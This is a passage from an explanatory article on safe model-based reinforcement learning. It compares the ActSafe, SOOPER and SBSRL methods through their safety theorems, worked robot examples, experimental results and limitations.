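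The robot runs the slow policy and measures how far it slides when it brakes. Models A, B and C predict slides of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 metres. The robot measures 0.2 metres, with a sensor whose error almost never exceeds 0.15 metres. Model C is off by 0.4 metres, so ActSafe discards it. This lowers the fast policy's pessimistic cost to 18, and ActSafe allows that policy before the robot has ever driven fast. If the predictions of A and B differ most about how the robot moves at speed, ActSafe will run the fast policy next, whatever its reward. If the robot had measured a slide of 0.55 metres, ActSafe would have discarded A and B instead and would never have allowed the fast policy.

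Running the slow policy could settle the question because grip affects the robot at both speeds. If the models' predictions differed only at high speed, the robot would first need intermediate-speed policies that were both safe and informative.

### What the theorem guarantees

The proof for ActSafe assumes the following:

- The dynamics and the cost change gradually, so a small change in the state or action can have only a limited effect. All policies are continuous.
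- The reward and cost functions are known and bounded.
- The noise at each step is independent and Gaussian, with the same variance everywhere.
- The dynamics belong to the family of functions that the chosen Gaussian process can learn, and their complexity stays below a fixed bound. This makes the model's uncertainty calibrated: with probability at least 1 − δ, the real dynamics never leave the plausible set.
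- The agent starts with at least one safe policy.

Walking robots strain the assumption of gradual change whenever a foot touches the ground.

If the assumptions hold, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that ActSafe runs has an expected cost within the limit. This probability covers all episodes together. A single episode can still exceed the limit, because the limit applies to expected cost.

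An agent that repeated its starting policy forever would be just as safe. The sample-complexity bound adds that ActSafe also learns to perform well after a finite number of episodes n, which has to satisfy

n / (γₙ βₙ⁴) ≥ (H + 1) · T⁶ · K / ε²

Here ε is the acceptable shortfall in reward, and H is the number of times the safe set has to expand. γₙ measures how much the agent could learn about the dynamics from n episodes, and K stands for the remaining constants. After n episodes, ActSafe can choose a policy whose reward is within ε of the best policy reachable in H expansions.

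Halving ε at least quadruples the required number of episodes, and lengthening episodes from 100 steps to Safety Gym's 1,000 multiplies that number by at least a million. The bound therefore proves that exploration can end, but it's no use for estimating how long a real robot would take.

The theorem also doesn't show that a model saves samples. The ActSafe paper describes model-free methods with similar guarantees, which adjust a controller's parameters directly and have learned safely from little data on real systems. Those methods work only for controllers with few parameters. ActSafe's camera-based policy has 750,000, but the theorem doesn't cover that version of ActSafe.

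### ActSafe in experiments

The tests closest to the theorem used Gaussian processes on a pendulum with a speed limit and a cart-pole with a limit on the cart's position. ActSafe incurred no safety costs over ten episodes of exploration. A version that planned with only the average prediction violated the limits, as did OPAX, which explores without constraints. Even these tests departed from the theorem, because the program used the highest cost among a finite number of simulated trajectories and discouraged violations with a large penalty instead of forbidding them.

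For tasks with camera images, ActSafe used an ensemble of neural world models. It replaced the worst case with

predicted cost + λ · disagreement between the networks

at every step. A large enough λ would make this estimate pessimistic, but the researchers set λ by hand.

They also gave every agent a 200,000-step warm-up (4 per cent of the 5 million training steps) with no safety requirement, because they consider it impractical to ensure safety with an untrained network and no prior knowledge.

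In Safety Gym, ActSafe violated the limit much less than CPO, LAMBDA and a version of SafeDreamer, though its reward was slightly below LAMBDA's. ActSafe exceeded the limit when it used LAMBDA's method of enforcing constraints, so pessimism alone wasn't enough. In a test where a simulated humanoid had to walk through a field of poles, ActSafe had far fewer violations than OPAX.

### SOOPER's fallback policy

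Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, object that ActSafe's first phase spends computation and samples on a policy unrelated to the task. Its guarantee also allows arbitrarily poor performance until that phase ends. Their method, SOOPER, pursues reward from the first episode and keeps the safe starting policy as a fallback. Before each action, it calculates

cost so far + pessimistic cost of taking this action and then following the fallback

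with later costs discounted. If the total reaches the limit, the fallback takes over. Suppose the limit is 25 and the robot has already accumulated a cost of 10. SOOPER allows an action with a pessimistic future cost of 12, but one with a cost of 17 triggers the fallback.

The agent trains on simulated episodes that end as soon as the fallback would take over. It then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the fallback would still earn, so it learns to avoid triggering the fallback when it can safely earn more by itself. SOOPER also adds a bonus for visiting uncertain states.

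Wendl and colleagues prove safety under assumptions similar to ActSafe's. They also prove that the total reward lost during learning, compared with the best safe policy, grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode approaches zero.

The tested version of SOOPER combines a PETS-style ensemble with MBPO-style training, so the proof doesn't cover it. On five simulated tasks, the starting policy came from a simulator with slightly wrong dynamics. SOOPER stayed within the safety limit on all five and performed about as well as or better than every baseline that also stayed within it. SOOPER was then trained on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, it roughly doubled the starting policy's reward and met the safety constraint throughout.

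### SBSRL: a finite number of sampled models

ActSafe's theorem requires the highest cost over infinitely many plausible models, which is generally impossible to compute. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove safety for a method that checks only a finite number. Their method, SBSRL, draws M complete dynamics functions from a Gaussian process and requires a policy to satisfy

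J^c(π, fᵢ) ≤ d − margin, for every i from 1 to M

With enough samples, at least one is probably within a small distance ζ (zeta) of the real dynamics everywhere. SBSRL doesn't need to know which one, because the policy has to be safe under all of them. The margin covers the remaining difference:

margin = ζ · √k · T² · c_max / σ

where k is the number of state variables, c_max the highest cost per step and σ the standard deviation of the noise. After each episode, SBSRL also clips the samples to the range that the updated Gaussian process considers plausible.

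The required number of samples grows exponentially with k. Suppose a random sample has a 10 per cent chance of being close enough in any one state variable. With one variable, 29 samples give a 95 per cent chance that at least one sample is close enough, but with four variables, the same chance requires about 30,000.

Even 10 per cent is optimistic. With four state variables, 100-step episodes, a highest cost of 1 and a noise level of 0.1, a margin of 5 requires ζ to be 0.000025. A random function is very unlikely to match the real dynamics that closely everywhere. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the required number of samples can be large, but report that far fewer were enough in practice. They used 30 samples with Gaussian processes and five networks in the neural version.

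### Exploring only when necessary

SBSRL has no separate exploration phase and no bonus for uncertainty. It picks the safe policy with the highest predicted reward, provided that the total uncertainty along the policy's path reaches a threshold. Suppose three policies are safe:

| Policy | Predicted reward | Uncertainty along its path |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 100 | 3 |
| Detour | 90 | 6 |
| Unfamiliar route | 60 | 12 |

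With a threshold of 5, SBSRL takes the detour. ActSafe would take the unfamiliar route during its exploration phase. A method that adds a bonus of λ times the uncertainty would take the direct route if λ is 1, the detour if λ is 4 and the unfamiliar route if λ is 10.

The threshold also needs tuning, but it has no effect while the policy with the highest reward is informative enough. If no safe policy reaches the threshold, SBSRL stops exploring and picks the safe policy with the highest predicted reward. With the threshold used in the proof, exploration stops after a finite number of episodes, when the model accurately predicts the reward and cost of every remaining safe policy.

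### SBSRL in experiments

With Gaussian processes, SBSRL stayed within the limits on pendulum and cart-pole tasks and came close to the best possible return. A version that applied the limits only to the average model violated them on both tasks. On the pendulum, SBSRL reached a good policy faster than ActSafe did with three or five episodes of pure exploration.

The proof doesn't apply to these main tests because they used PETS's TS1 method, which draws a new random outcome at every step instead of following one sampled function. The team also tested a version with fixed functions, as the proof requires. It had no violations either and earned similar returns, but it still used only 30 samples.

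Vignola and colleagues state that the theorems don't apply to the neural version, which is a heuristic. They tested it on the same type of race car as SOOPER. A safe but mediocre policy first collected 25,000 real samples, about seven minutes of driving at 60 samples per second. SBSRL then trained for 75 episodes in each of three runs. It improved on the starting policy's reward and kept the cost of collisions within a limit that allowed light contact with the tyres. A version that used only the networks' average cost estimate had higher costs.

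On five simulated tasks, with 25 runs each, SBSRL stayed within the limit and earned higher rewards than the safe baselines. MBPO exceeded the limit on some tasks. Each method was tested by its own designers, and Andreas Krause of ETH Zurich co-wrote the papers on all four methods, so there is no independent comparison yet.

### The cost of pessimism

In the Gaussian process tests, ActSafe ended with a lower reward than the less cautious methods. Pessimism can also delay learning. In the delivery example, an agent that used the average cost would have driven fast in the first episode. ActSafe had to drive slowly for an episode first, but this would have avoided a cost of 40 if Model C had been right.

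Safe exploration can take fewer steps than unconstrained exploration. On a cart-pole task with rare rewards, ActSafe found a good policy after 1 million exploration steps, while OPAX failed after 1 million and succeeded after 1.25 million. As and colleagues attribute the difference to the smaller region ActSafe had to explore, since OPAX also spent time in unsafe states.

A more serious limitation is that SBSRL may never find some good policies. Its theorem guarantees near-optimal performance only among policies connected to a starting policy by a continuous series of safe policies. Suppose a robot can walk around a gap or leap across it, but every shorter leap ends in a fall. Even if the full leap is safe, the robot can't work up to it through a series of safe attempts, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will learn to leap.

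### Without a safe start or a correct model

If no starting policy is safe under all the initial models, ActSafe has no policy it is allowed to run. A designer could narrow the set of models until some policy qualifies, but a narrower set is more likely to exclude the real dynamics.

In practice, the starting knowledge came from simulators, recorded data or an unsafe warm-up. One SOOPER test used 2 million recorded samples, and the data for SBSRL's simulated tests came from a policy that may have been unsafe. Outside a simulator, any accidents during this preparation would be real, as they would be in CARL's first phase.

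If the real dynamics lie outside the plausible set, the guarantee no longer applies. Suppose the delivery robot's floor has good grip except for a patch of oil that only the fast policy crosses, and that driving fast really costs 60. The robot still slides 0.2 metres in the braking test. This fits Models A and B, so the test doesn't expose the problem, and ActSafe admits the fast policy with a pessimistic cost of 18. A slide of 1 metre would have shown that all three models were wrong.

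Berkenkamp and colleagues accept that safe learning is generally impossible without assumptions about the dynamics. In a system that can change abruptly, even a small change in policy can produce completely different behavior.
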